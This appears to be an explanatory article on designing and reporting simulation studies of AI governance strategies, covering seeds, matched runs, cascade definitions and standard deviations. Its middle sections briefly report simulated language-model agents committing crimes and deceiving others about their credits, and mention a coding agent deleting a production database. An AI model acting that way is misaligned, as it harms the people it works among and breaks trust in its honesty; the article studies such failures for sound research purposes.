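# Reporting simulation results for AI governance strategies: mean, spread and the limits of simulated evidence

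## What a simulated governance study measures

A simulated governance study is a computer experiment that compares ways of controlling a population of AI agents. An AI agent is a program that plans how to do a task, acts using its tools, observes the result and repeats the process. Most current agents are built on a large language model. When many agents trade, delegate work and pass data to one another, they can cause failures that no single agent would cause alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) gives collusion and coordination failures as examples, and argues that the markets and networks in which agents interact need their own rules.

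A *governance strategy* is a set of one or more rules for monitoring, limiting or sanctioning simulated agents. Examples include a tax on each transaction, a random audit, and a circuit breaker, which suspends an agent once its record gets bad enough. Researchers simulate a small artificial world under each strategy in turn and record how much goes wrong. A *run* is one complete execution of the simulation under one strategy. Chance affects every run, so researchers repeat each strategy many times and report an average with some measure of spread. The meaning of that average depends on choices they make well before they compute it.

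The economist Thomas Schelling used agent-based modelling to study social questions in 1971. *Agent-Based Modelling* (Shoukat and Moghadas, 2020) divides any such model into agents, an environment that places them in relation to each other, and rules for how they interact. A governance study adds a strategy that intervenes and a log from which to compute the outcomes.

### Why researchers simulate

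The alternative to simulation is to observe real agents under real rules, but *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes real-world data on agent failures as scarce. Public incident databases include a harm only once it is public, and organisations worried about their reputation have reason to keep quiet. The databases therefore over-represent dramatic cases, such as a coding agent that deleted a live production database, and miss the subtle failures that organisations find internally.

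Researchers cannot put deceptive agents into a working hospital or payment system to see whether an audit catches them. They have used simulated societies to study hurricanes, universal basic income and the spread of inflammatory messages, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many such experiments would be unethical or impossible on human populations. It also describes a misinformation study by Li and colleagues, who changed the rules of a simulated platform and measured the effect on the whole network, as a governance study would. Public accuracy labels and the blocking of particular influencers worked, but encouraging comments made no significant difference.

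A simulation also lets researchers start two strategies from the same state and expose them, as far as possible, to the same accidents. A real company that switches on a circuit breaker in March cannot rerun February with the breaker on to see what difference it would have made.

People differ on how much to expect from simulation. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) says that simulation is useful for exposing unintended consequences and adaptive responses before a rule takes effect, and explicitly not for prediction. Studies that report a percentage reduction in incidents encourage readers to treat the result as a prediction.

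### One run, step by step

One example of a governance simulator is SWARM, from *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026). Its baseline scenario has no governance and five scripted agents: three honest, one opportunistic and one deceptive. A run lasts 20 epochs of 15 steps each.

Before the first step, the researcher sets the *seed*. Computers ordinarily use a formula to generate numbers that look random, and the seed is the number that starts the formula. It therefore fixes the run's chance events. With scripted agents, running the same program with the same seed reproduces the run. Aiersilan and Savitt use five seeds (42, 123, 456, 789 and 1024) for every scenario.

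At each step one agent proposes an interaction to another. The interaction is either beneficial or harmful, but nobody can observe which, so the program estimates it from traces: progress on the task, rounds of rework, objections from a verifier together with flags for tool misuse, and the other agent's engagement. It combines these into a score *v* between −1 and 1, with a weight of 0.4 on task progress and 0.2 on each of the other three signals. It then converts the score into a probability *p* that the interaction is beneficial:

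p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

A made-up interaction might have task progress of 0.5, one round of rework, no objections or flags, and no change in engagement. SWARM's formulas turn these into signals of 0.5, −0.4, 1 and 0. The score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.32, which makes *p* about 0.655. The program calculates expected harm as (1 − p) × h, where *h* is a size of harm the researchers chose beforehand. In the baseline *h* is 2, so the expected harm here is 0.69.

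If the scenario includes a strategy, it now intervenes. A tax adds a cost to the interaction. An audit selects each interaction with a set probability and fines any violation it detects. The circuit breaker freezes an agent for a fixed number of epochs once its running toxicity (a measure built from 1 − p) passes a threshold or its violations exceed a limit. Because frozen agents drop out and reputations carry over, one early intervention can alter everything after it. Shoukat and Moghadas warn that even the order in which a simulator gives agents their turns may change the overall result.

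The program writes every interaction to a log. Every outcome the study reports is calculated from that log after the last epoch ends.

Runs with language-model agents follow the same pattern but involve more text. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), the agents play institutions such as a treasury or a parliament. At each step, they receive the current state and recent events and write out an action. Another program, the game master, determines what happens and updates the shared world. The researchers kept the game master strictly reactive, so it could not inject a corrupt event or steer a decision. Otherwise, they might have measured its behaviour instead of the agents'.

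### From the log to the outcomes

A simulation log records events. Researchers have to write rules for counting cascades, false positives and total harm from those events, and two reasonable rules can give very different numbers.

A *cascade* is a failure that spreads from one agent or component to others. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) describes a typical example from mobile networks. A tool that recommends antenna settings receives a faulty update. Its vendor notices and restricts the tool on its own systems, but another vendor's agent isn't informed and keeps applying the recommendations. The bad settings spread from single cells to whole slices of the network. This is clearly a cascade, but is it still the same one if the agent stops using the tool for a day and then resumes?

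The electricity industry has had to answer this kind of question with real data. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) analyzes 14 years of power-line outages at a North American utility. It counts an outage as the start of a new cascade if at least an hour has passed since the previous one, because grid operators usually complete their response within that time. This rule groups 10,942 automatic outages into 6,687 cascades, 84% of which never get past the initial outages. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) excludes those to study how cascades spread, which leaves 1,098. The number of cascades in the same log therefore depends on whether a failure that stops at once counts as one. The 2017 paper argues that a fair statistical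 analysis should include the short cascades, since they usually represent successes of the system and leaving them out makes cascading look worse than it is.

This rule groups outages only by timing, so two unrelated outages forty minutes apart in the same storm count as one cascade. If a simulator's log records which agent used whose output, researchers can link failures by cause instead, which is better. Without such records, a study of software agents needs its own time threshold, because there is no reason to apply grid operators' one-hour threshold to them.

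Cascade counts also depend on the unit. *Recursive Governance* (2026) presents a network in which one agent's failure blocks exactly six others that depend on it, directly or through intermediaries. This could be reported as one cascade, six affected agents, or seven if the first is included. Some authors also use "cascade" more broadly. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) passed 60 cases, each in four versions, through a chain of decision, audit and escalation stages, and also counted a badly formatted output or a missing record as a cascade failure. Rahman says the resulting rate describes the tested sequences and does not estimate how often deployed systems fail. The rate is also not comparable to a count of failures that spread between agents.

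A *false positive* is a harmless action or agent that the strategy wrongly blocks or sanctions. To count one, the researcher has to know what was harmless, and here simulation has a real advantage, because the researcher can assign the truth. In *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026) every node in a network is productive, harmless or dangerous by construction, while the controller works from a noisy reading of those types. A productive node that the controller misreads as dangerous is a candidate for wrongful control. Things get murkier with the six blocked agents above. If one of them would have worked perfectly well despite the failure upstream, it is a casualty of the cascade under one rule and a false positive under another. (A rate also needs a denominator, and the share of harmless agents that a strategy blocks is a different quantity from the share of blocked agents that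 were harmless.)

The *harm total* is the sum of the harm scores that the simulation assigns to events in one run, and someone has to choose those scores. The interaction worked out above scores 0.69 with the baseline's *h* of 2, but it would score 1.04 with the *h* of 3 that Aiersilan and Savitt set in SWARM's strict-governance scenario. A harm total built from these scores would rise by half with no change in what any agent did. Some researchers use a second language model as a judge to assign the scores. This makes the choice harder to see, and Reid and colleagues caution that such a judge may make the same mistakes as the system it grades.

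### Ten matched runs

The following data set gives the number of cascades in each of ten runs without governance and ten runs with a circuit breaker. The numbers are invented, not simulator output, and serve only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Seed (invented data) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 4 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 6.0 |
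| Circuit breaker | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |

The two runs in each column are *matched runs*, which share a seed and, as far as possible, the same chance events. Seed 9 is a bad draw under either strategy, and seed 6 is a mild one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) also uses matched runs and explains that differences between paired runs vary less when both contain the same random draws.

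The *mean* is the sum of the counts divided by the number of runs. The ten counts add up to 60 without governance and 40 with the circuit breaker, so the means are 6.0 and 4.0.

The *standard deviation* (SD) expresses how far single runs typically lie from the mean. For the first row, subtract 6 from each count:

−2, 0, −3, 3, −1, −4, 1, −2, 6, 2

Squaring removes the signs and gives 4, 0, 9, 9, 1, 16, 1, 4, 36 and 4, which add up to 84. Dividing by nine, one less than the number of runs, gives 9.33, and the square root of that is the SD, 3.06. Dividing by nine instead of ten corrects for calculating the mean from the same ten runs, which makes the squared deviations slightly too small on average. Aiersilan and Savitt divide by the full number of runs, which would give 2.90 here. Seed 9, a bad run, contributes 36 of the 84 and so has a large effect on the SD.

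With an SD of 3.06, the next run will probably give a result around 6, though 3 or 9 is quite possible. The *standard error* (SE) measures how precisely the ten runs estimate the mean. It is the SD divided by the square root of the number of independent runs, and it expresses how far the estimated mean would typically lie from the simulator's true mean, the value that an endless series of runs would settle on. Halving the SE takes four times as many runs. Adding runs does not systematically shrink the SD, but it makes the estimate of the SD more precise. A *confidence interval* uses the same information to give a range around the estimated mean, built by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. Which of the three a study should report depends on the claim it is meant to support.

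### Precision and resemblance

The true value in that last definition is a property of the simulator. Suppose the invented data set were extended to a hundred thousand runs and the means stayed at 6.0 and 4.0. The *Monte Carlo error*, the error due only to the finite number of runs, would be close to zero. But if the programmed agents failed twice as often as real ones, both means could still be far from the real-world values, and nothing in the hundred thousand runs would show it.

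Any simulated result raises two separate questions. The first is how precisely the runs estimate the simulator's own average, which more runs will answer. The second is whether the simulator resembles the system it is meant to represent, which takes evidence from outside the simulation. Shoukat and Moghadas draw a related distinction between chance events inside a model, whose effect repeated runs can average out, and uncertain parameter values, which researchers have to vary deliberately (a *sensitivity analysis*) or fit to observations. Comparing the model's behaviour with data from the real system is called *validation*.

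In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026), Prakash, Lind and Sisodia simulated four governance conditions in three synthetic hospital organisations over six monthly steps. Their own framework reduced incident rates by 56 to 63% compared with no governance. They state that all the event probabilities and detection rates in the model are assumptions. The framework's advantage held up when they varied these assumptions, except when adoption stalled, which removed about 80% of the benefit. These tests are useful for understanding the model, but further runs cannot show whether a real hospital would see a reduction anywhere near 56%.

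Grid engineers can compare simulated cascading outages with 14 years of recorded ones. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues urge this comparison because real outages include every mechanism by which failures spread, while each simulation includes only some. Most builders of agent simulations have no such record. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) still says simulation may be the best tool available before deployment, but warns that each simplification creates a blind spot. For example, an agent tested with a handful of tools may choose badly once it has many. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* ranks its own evidence low in a hierarchy of evidence because there is no observable system to check its simulation against.

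SWARM's results are a fair example of what readers will encounter. In one set of runs, mean toxicity over five seeds was 0.3150 with an SD of 0.0062, so it varied very little between seeds. But Aiersilan and Savitt list among their limitations that nobody has calibrated the conversion of scores to probabilities against human judgements, and that their scripted agents do not adapt to the governance rules.

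## Designing the runs: seeds, baselines and how many are enough

Before the first run of a simulated comparison, researchers should fix the outcomes and the main comparison, define what the world looks like without governance, choose the seeds, decide how many runs to make, and set up the log. If they make these decisions after seeing the results, they can easily pick the counting rule, seeds or stopping point that makes the results look better.

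### One run per condition

Emergence World is a simulated town where ten language-model agents live for 15 days. It has a town hall, a police station and more than 120 tools, a few of which let agents punch, steal or commit arson. *Emergence World*, a May 2026 post on Emergence AI's website, compares five towns with identical roles, rules and starting conditions. In four towns, a single model ran all the agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth town mixed the four models. The Gemini town had 683 crimes, the mixed town 352, the Grok town 183, the GPT-5-mini town 2 and the Claude town none. All the agents in the Grok town were dead after about four days.

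The conditions here are models, not governance strategies, but the problem is the same. With one run per condition, a researcher can't tell how much of a difference comes from the condition and how much from luck. Suppose the researcher behind the invented data set in the first section had run each strategy only once, without matching the runs. There are 100 ways to pair one of the ten ungoverned counts with one of the ten circuit-breaker counts. The circuit breaker has more cascades in 24 of these pairs and ties in 11, so the researcher would have about a one in four chance of ranking the strategies in the wrong order.

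Emergence AI states that it ran each configuration "several times", that the numbers varied while the overall character of each town stayed the same, and that its figures come from one representative run. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the same study, repeats this without giving the number of runs and declines to make statistical claims about how the models rank. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), a Fortune article, is less careful. It does not mention repeated runs, and its headline calls Claude "the safest".

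The strength of the evidence from the repeats depends on the unreported number of runs. If "several" means three, a town that stays crime-free in only 37% of runs would still have a 5% chance of producing three crime-free runs in a row. By the same standard, ten crime-free runs would rule out crime-free rates below about 74%.

The difference between no crimes and 683 is probably too large to be due to luck, given that the repeats looked alike. The finer findings are much weaker. Emergence AI concludes that Claude agents picked up coercive tactics from their neighbours in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues count punches, thefts and arson there, and find three violations in the Claude agents' 8,168 actions, all by one agent. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 violations. (Emergence AI's post reports 352 crimes for the mixed town, perhaps from another run or a wider counting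 rule.) If one of those two agents had died on the first day, the total could have been about half as large. The ten agents in a town are also not ten independent observations, because they react to one another. The unit of analysis is therefore the town, and the published figures show one town per condition.

### Outcomes and the main comparison

Gemini's and Grok's towns both had about 46 crimes per day, but Gemini's total was almost four times as high (683 to 183) because its agents lasted the full fifteen days and Grok's lasted only about four. Researchers should use the total if they are studying damage over a fixed period, and the daily rate if they are studying how agents behave while active. They should decide which they are studying before they see either number.

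Akkil and colleagues track eleven indicators, and the towns rank differently from one indicator to the next. Claude's town had no crimes but the most verified deception, nearly all of it by agents who begged for credits and falsely claimed to have none. A language-model classifier flagged 29 deceptions there. The researchers confirmed 18 against the ledger and excluded 11 that belonged to declared experiments by the agents, and they acknowledge that this exclusion is a choice of definition. In the mixed town they confirmed only 12 of 28 flags, so the raw counts alone would have made the two towns look about equally dishonest.

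The plan should name one main outcome with its counting rule, one main comparison, and the smallest difference that would change a decision. The study can still report other outcomes as secondary. In their hospital simulation, Prakash and colleagues compared five pairs of governance conditions on seven measures in three organisations, making 105 comparisons. They regard the pair that sets their own framework against a generic risk-management regime as the most informative, because it tests whether the framework's extra parts add anything. A researcher who commits to a main outcome and comparison in advance cannot later present whichever of the 105 came out best as the main result.

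For the invented data set, the main outcome is the number of cascades per run, and the main comparison is between the circuit breaker and no governance. The aim is to estimate the difference to within 0.25 cascades.

### A baseline without governance

A no-governance baseline should match the governed runs in everything except what the strategy does to the agents. Emergence World has no such baseline. Every town had the same constitution, prohibitions and voting system, so its results can show how different models behave under those rules but not what the rules changed.

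A baseline can easily differ from the governed run in more than the strategy being tested. Suppose an audit finds 30 violations in a governed run. If the researcher counts only violations that somebody found, the baseline has none, because nobody looked, and the audit appears to cause violations. The simulator therefore has to log events the same way under both strategies, whether or not anyone in the simulation notices them.

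Language-model agents complicate the baseline further because a prompt that mentions fines may change what an agent does even if nobody ever collects one. If the baseline prompt still mentions fines, the comparison measures the effect of collecting them and leaves out the effect of the warning. The researcher may want to measure only the effect of collection, but the report has to say so. It also has to say that any safety training in the models stays in place under "no governance", so the comparison leaves out its effect too.

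Prakash and colleagues define their baseline as agents that hospitals deploy without central oversight. It includes no detection or mitigation, and records of each agent's owner and function get worse over time. That decline is an assumption, and assuming a steeper one would make any governance look better. They also ran two conditions between this baseline and their full framework, a plain registry of agents and the generic risk-management regime. This is good practice because few organisations have no controls at all, so a new strategy should have to beat the basic controls they may already use.

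### Choosing seeds

After settling the outcomes and the baseline, the researcher needs to write a list of seeds before running any simulations. This timing matters much more than which numbers are on the list. The integers from 1 upwards are a good choice because nobody will suspect that the researcher picked them for their results. Using the same list in every scenario, as the SWARM study did, at least prevents the researcher from picking favourable seeds for one scenario and unfavourable ones for another.

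In the invented data set, seeds 4, 7 and 9 each have three fewer cascades with the circuit breaker, and seeds 3, 6 and 8 each have one fewer. A researcher who made all ten runs but published only three could report a benefit of 3.0 or 1.0 from genuine output, while the average over all ten is 2.0.

Researchers can bias their results without meaning to, by rerunning a seed because its result looks wrong or by dropping runs that crashed. If runaway agents flood the log until the program runs out of memory, the crashed runs are the worst runs, and dropping them makes the strategy look safer than it is. Researchers should decide in advance how to handle crashed runs and report how many there were.

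The final comparison also needs seeds that were not used for tuning. A researcher who adjusts the circuit breaker's threshold until it does well on seeds 1 to 10 has fitted it to the particular random events those seeds produce.

### Matching the runs

Statisticians call the technique behind matched runs *common random numbers*. Its benefit follows from a formula for the variance of a difference (the variance is the square of the SD):

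Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Here X is the number of cascades without governance, and Y is the number with the circuit breaker. The covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how much the two rise and fall together. For unrelated runs it is zero, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. In the invented data set, this is 9.33 + 5.78 = 15.11, which gives an SD of 3.89. In the matched runs the covariance is 7.22, so the variance of the difference is 15.11 − 2 × 7.22 = 0.67, and the SD is 0.82. The variance is smaller because a bad seed raises both counts, and subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect.

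Two runs that share a seed can still give the same event different random numbers. The seed fixes only the sequence of numbers, and many simulators take every number from that one sequence in the order that events need them. Suppose part of the sequence is 0.62, 0.08, 0.91, 0.33, and an agent's tool fails when its number is below 0.10. Without governance, agents A, B and C take the first three numbers, and B's tool fails. Now add a random audit that needs a number to decide whether to inspect anybody. The audit takes 0.62, so A gets 0.08 and its tool fails, while B gets 0.91 and its tool works. If twenty other agents depend on B, the audit will appear to have prevented a large cascade, even though it did nothing to A or B.

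A circuit breaker shifts the sequence the other way, because a frozen agent stops drawing random numbers and every later event uses an earlier number in the sequence. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, describe the same problem in disease models. Two simulations with the same seed may start out identical, but their outcomes quickly become uncorrelated after the first difference. A vaccine that can only help may then appear to increase the burden of disease.

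*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains what goes wrong here. The runs of each strategy are still a valid sample of that strategy, and their average still estimates the right quantity. But the two runs in a pair are no longer linked, so the random variation they were meant to share doesn't cancel when they are compared, and the researcher has no grounds for saying that the circuit breaker prevented a particular cascade at seed 9.

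The usual fix is to give each kind of event its own stream of random numbers, with separate streams for task arrivals, faults, the agents' choices and the governance strategy. The audit then draws from its own stream, so A, B and C keep their numbers. Buffalo and colleagues call this approach coarse because the order of draws still matters within a stream. If the circuit breaker freezes A and A stops drawing from the fault stream, B gets the number A would have drawn.

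Klein and colleagues divide the streams further, using a separate one for every kind of decision and moving each stream to a fixed position at the start of every time step. Each agent has a fixed slot in the list of draws, so an absent agent's slot goes unused and the other agents' numbers stay the same. For events that involve two agents, they compute the number from both agents' draws, so adding or removing a third agent doesn't change it. In some of their applications, this cut the number of runs needed for a given standard error more than tenfold.

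Buffalo and colleagues remove the dependence on order by computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "tool fault, agent B, step 40". The same event then gets the same number under every strategy, whatever happened earlier. Some events occur in only one of the two runs, which is a real effect of the strategy and not a fault in the matching. For example, an agent that the circuit breaker has frozen makes no choices, so its choices in the baseline have no counterpart.

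Their paper also suggests an easy test. They imagine a placebo vaccine that protects nobody but makes the program draw one extra random number for each recipient. In a badly built simulator, this vaccine changes the epidemic. A governance researcher can do the same with a placebo circuit breaker, which runs all its code but has a threshold that no agent can reach. With the same seed, the placebo run should reproduce the baseline event for event. If it doesn't, the runs are not properly matched. Buffalo and colleagues caution that a simulator can pass this test and still mismatch events elsewhere.

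### What a seed cannot fix

A seed controls only the simulator's own random numbers. A hosted language model runs on its provider's computers, which use separate random numbers to choose each word. Some providers let the user set a seed, usually without promising identical output. Small numerical differences between servers can change a word even at settings meant to remove randomness. One changed word can alter an agent's next action, and the two runs of a pair then diverge for reasons unrelated to governance.

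Emergence World includes live New York weather, news and internet access. Akkil and colleagues note that an experimenter can turn these feeds off, which would make conditions identical except for variation in the language models. They also point out that once a vendor retires a model, experimenters cannot repeat a run exactly and have to use the closest successor.

Researchers can still match the starting state, the tasks, their arrival times and the tool faults, and treat the model's variation as part of chance. Saving the model's answers and replaying them helps only until the two runs send the model different text. The order of the runs also matters, because someone who does all the baseline runs in March and all the circuit-breaker runs in April cannot tell the breaker's effect from that of an unannounced model update. Running both strategies on seed 1, then both on seed 2, and so on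 spreads any such update across both strategies.

### The number of runs

The number of runs depends on how precise the answer has to be. A 95% confidence interval for a mean extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 SDs of its centre. The standard error is the SD divided by √n, so the half-width of the interval is

h = 1.96 × SD / √n

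Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 × SD / h)²

The invented runs without governance have an SD of 3.06. Estimating their mean to within half a cascade takes (1.96 × 3.06 / 0.5)² runs, or 144 after rounding up.

The same formula works for the difference between two strategies, with the SD of the difference in place of the SD of single runs. The table gives the number of runs needed, based on the invented data set. In one case, noise from a language model reduces the correlation between paired runs (the covariance divided by the product of the two SDs) to 0.5.

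| What to estimate (invented data) | SD | Half-width | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean without governance | 3.06 | 0.5 | 144 |
| Difference, matched runs | 0.82 | 0.25 | 41 pairs |
| Difference, weakly matched runs | 2.79 | 0.25 | 478 pairs |
| Difference, unmatched runs | 3.89 | 0.25 | 929 per strategy |

Matching reduces the total from 1,858 runs to 82. The invented data set is unusually kind to it, with a correlation of 0.98, and a real study should not expect as much. A small trial will show what the match is worth, since the researcher only has to compare the SD of the paired differences with the SD that unmatched runs would give. (The analysis should then use the differences too, which a later section covers.)

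The formula needs an SD before the study has produced one, so researchers estimate it from a pilot, a small first batch of runs. Ten runs are too few for a good estimate. If cascade counts were roughly normal, an SD of 3.06 from ten runs would be compatible with a true SD anywhere between 2.1 and 5.6, and the required number of runs, estimated at 144, could be anywhere from 68 to 478. Huang, Morvan and colleagues (2019), in *SPSC*, give 150 runs as the conventional pilot. They also state the target as a share of the mean, conventionally 5%. For the invented data set that is 0.3 cascades, which takes 399 runs.

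In Huang and colleagues' example, a simulation of predators and prey, they calculated from a pilot that estimating the number of prey to within 5% would take 1,219 runs. Predators would take 3,600, because their numbers varied more relative to their mean. A study with several outcomes has to use the largest figure. For a target of 0.5%, Huang and colleagues give 7,249,285 runs, but this looks like a mistake. A target ten times as strict needs a hundred times as many runs, which is 360,000 with the same pilot.

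Enough runs to estimate the mean may still be too few to catch rare disasters. Predators and prey both died out in 0.65% of 30,000 runs of this model. Huang and colleagues then made 1,000 batches of 50 runs, and only 23.6% of the batches contained at least one such extinction. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 460 runs. To improve the chance with few runs, they propose stopping all the runs at intervals, grouping similar ones, and continuing from copies of one representative of each group. This raised the share of batches containing an extinction to 33.2%. If the main worry in a governance study is a rare collapse of the whole system, the number of runs should be large enough to make seeing one likely.

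### Deciding when to stop

Some researchers prefer to decide when they have enough runs by checking the results as they accumulate. *When is Enough Enough?* (Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman, 2026) proposes a stopping rule called the Ω test. The researcher starts with at least 30 runs, divides the variance of each outcome by its mean and multiplies by 100, then recalculates this figure after each further run. The simulation stops when the figure for every outcome has changed by less than a threshold, Ω, for a set number of runs in a row. For paired runs, the variance has to be that of the difference. Lofgren and colleagues hope that the field will agree on common thresholds, much as it settled on 0.05 for p-values.

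Following the rule ensures that one more run will hardly change the estimated variance, but it does not guarantee any particular precision for the mean. With ten runs and the invented figures (a variance of 9.33 and a mean of 6), the index is 156, and an eleventh run with exactly six cascades would lower it by 15.6. With a hundred runs and the same mean and variance, such a run would lower it by only 1.6. The changes shrink as runs accumulate, whether or not the mean is precise enough for the researcher's purpose. The index also depends on units. It would be a hundred times as large if a researcher recorded harm in cents instead of dollars, so no single value of Ω can suit every study.

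*Consistency analysis* tests whether batches of simulation runs of a given size produce similar results. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil, 2019) describes the standard procedure. The researcher makes 20 batches at each of five sizes (1, 5, 50, 100 and 300 runs), for a total of 9,120 runs, all with the same settings. At each size, they compare the first batch with the other 19 using the *A-measure*, the probability that a random run from one batch scores higher than a random run from the other, with ties counting half. Identical batches have an A-measure of 0.5. The number of runs to use is the smallest batch size at which all 19 A-measures lie between 0.44 and 0.56.

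The ten ungoverned runs in the invented data set can be split into two batches of five that differ only in their random seeds. Seeds 1 to 5 have a mean of 5.4 cascades and seeds 6 to 10 a mean of 6.6, and a run from the second batch has more cascades than a run from the first with probability 0.58. Five runs are too few to tell a difference of this size from chance.

Consistency analysis shows that a second batch of the same size would probably look much like the first, but not that the batch is large enough to detect the difference between two strategies, which may be smaller than the tolerance. The 0.56 comes from a convention in psychology for a "small" effect, and Hamis and colleagues warn against adopting it blindly. The half-width formula has the advantage of a target measured in cascades, so a reader can judge whether half a cascade matters.

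All these rules are safe only if they don't depend on which strategy is winning. Suppose two strategies are equally good, and a researcher checks the 95% confidence interval for their difference after each batch of runs, planning to stop as soon as it excludes zero. A single check would give a false alarm 5% of the time. Five checks after equal batches raise that to about 14%, and ten to about 19%. With no limit on the number of checks, a false alarm becomes practically certain. Even when one strategy is better, stopping when its results look favourable tends to exaggerate its advantage, because they look favourable partly by luck.

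Lofgren and colleagues recognise that their rule resembles this practice, but argue that it depends only on the variance and that the researcher analyses the outcome after the variance has settled. This defence is mostly sound, but it is weaker for cascade counts, because the few terrible runs supply much of both the variance and the mean. Without seed 9, the SD in the invented data drops from 3.06 to 2.35 and the mean from 6.0 to 5.3. A rule that stops during a stretch without terrible runs will therefore tend to understate harm a little. The cleanest procedure is to estimate the SD from a pilot, calculate n, and then make exactly n new runs with new seeds.

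### Twelve thousand hospital runs

Prakash and colleagues made 12,000 runs, far more than most, with 1,000 for each of the 12 combinations of organisation and governance condition. Their three hospital organisations have 150, 400 and 800 beds and start with 4, 10 and 22 agents. In each simulated month, the program draws at random whether each of seven kinds of mishap happens to each agent. For example, an agent has a 5% chance of losing its responsible owner and a 4% base chance of suffering a prompt injection (an attack that slips instructions into the text an agent reads).

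Using 1,000 runs makes the estimated means very precise. In the middle-sized organisation, generic risk management led to 0.24 incidents per agent per month in the sixth month, and the researchers' own framework led to 0.12. They report the gap as 1.45 SDs, which implies an SD of about 0.08 and, with 1,000 runs, a half-width of about 0.005 for each mean. Prakash and colleagues recommend checking the means at 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 runs to see whether they have settled, but do not report the result. The check would probably have shown stable means, because even 250 runs would give a half-width of about 0.01.

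All 105 of Prakash and colleagues' comparisons were statistically significant at p < 0.001. But Lofgren and colleagues object to significance tests in simulation studies because enough runs will make any difference between two strategies significant, however small. With 1,000 runs per condition, a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations is typically enough to reach p < 0.001. Prakash and colleagues put more weight on the size of the differences.

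More runs reduce only the Monte Carlo error. The default model assumes that the framework is 50% effective in the first month and 97% effective by the sixth, which gives the middle-sized organisation 0.111 incidents per agent per month. When the researchers let adoption stall at about 74%, the figure was 0.186. The gap of 0.075 is about fifteen times the half-width of 0.005. A hundred times as many runs would reduce the half-width to 0.0005 but would not change the gap.

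### The log

The log for every run should record the seed, the code version, all settings, the strategy, the exact model, the date, each event in order, and whether the run finished. A reader who prefers another definition of a cascade can then recount the cascades without rerunning anything. Prakash and colleagues set the seed to 42 and supply their code, so anyone can regenerate all 12,000 runs. A seed and code are not enough to regenerate a run that uses hosted language models, so its log is the only full record of what happened.

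Akkil and colleagues release their prompts and configuration, but they provide run logs only for the representative runs. Readers can use these logs to recount the crimes in those five towns, and perhaps to find out why one count for the mixed town is 352 and another is 237, but not to find out how much a second run of the mixed town would differ from the first. With just the final counts from the other runs, readers could have calculated a mean and an SD for each town.

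## Reporting the mean and the spread

A paper on the invented data set could report the mean number of cascades in the ten runs without governance as 6.0 ± 3.1, 6.0 ± 1.0 or 6.0 ± 2.2. The 3.1 is the SD, the 1.0 is the SE and the 2.2 is half the width of a 95% confidence interval. All three are correct, but the paper has to name the one it uses. A reader who mistakes the 3.1 for an SE will infer an SD of 9.8, about three times the actual value.

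### The same ten runs, three ways

Eight of the ten runs lie within one SD of the mean, between 2.9 and 9.1 cascades. The SD is the figure for an operator who will deploy the system once and wants to know how far that one outcome could stray from the average. (Cascade counts cannot fall below zero and have a long upper tail, so the SD describes them imperfectly, as the next section explains.)

The SE is 3.06 / √10 = 0.97, and it matters when comparing the averages of two strategies. Only one of the ten runs lies within one SE of the mean, which is not a problem because the SE does not describe single runs. The SE is always the smallest of the three figures, so a study that reports it after an unlabelled ± can make its results look less variable than they are.

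The confidence interval is the mean plus or minus the SE times a multiplier that depends on the number of runs. For a large number of runs the multiplier is 1.96, the value used earlier to plan the number of runs. With ten runs the SD is a rougher estimate, and the *t distribution* allows for this by raising the multiplier to 2.26. The interval is then 6.0 ± 2.26 × 0.97, or 3.8 to 8.2.

A 95% confidence interval for the mean shows how precisely the mean has been estimated, but people often misread it as the range that contains 95% of runs. In the invented data set, it contains six of the ten runs. With a thousand runs and the same mean and SD, it would shrink to about 5.8 to 6.2 and contain only the runs with exactly six cascades.

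### Two formulas for the SD

The SD of 3.06 comes from the *sample formula*, which divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1. The *population formula* divides it by n and gives 2.90. The population formula is right for describing only these ten runs, but researchers nearly always want to describe the simulator that produced them, and the sample formula is better for that.

The sample SD is larger than the population SD by a factor of √(n / (n − 1)), which is 1.118 for five runs. Aiersilan and Savitt report a population SD of 0.0062 for toxicity over five seeds, which corresponds to a sample SD of 0.0069. The difference matters little in their case, but two studies with the same results can report different SDs. This can easily happen by accident because NumPy, a widely used Python library, divides by n by default, while the standard function in the statistics language R divides by n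 − 1.

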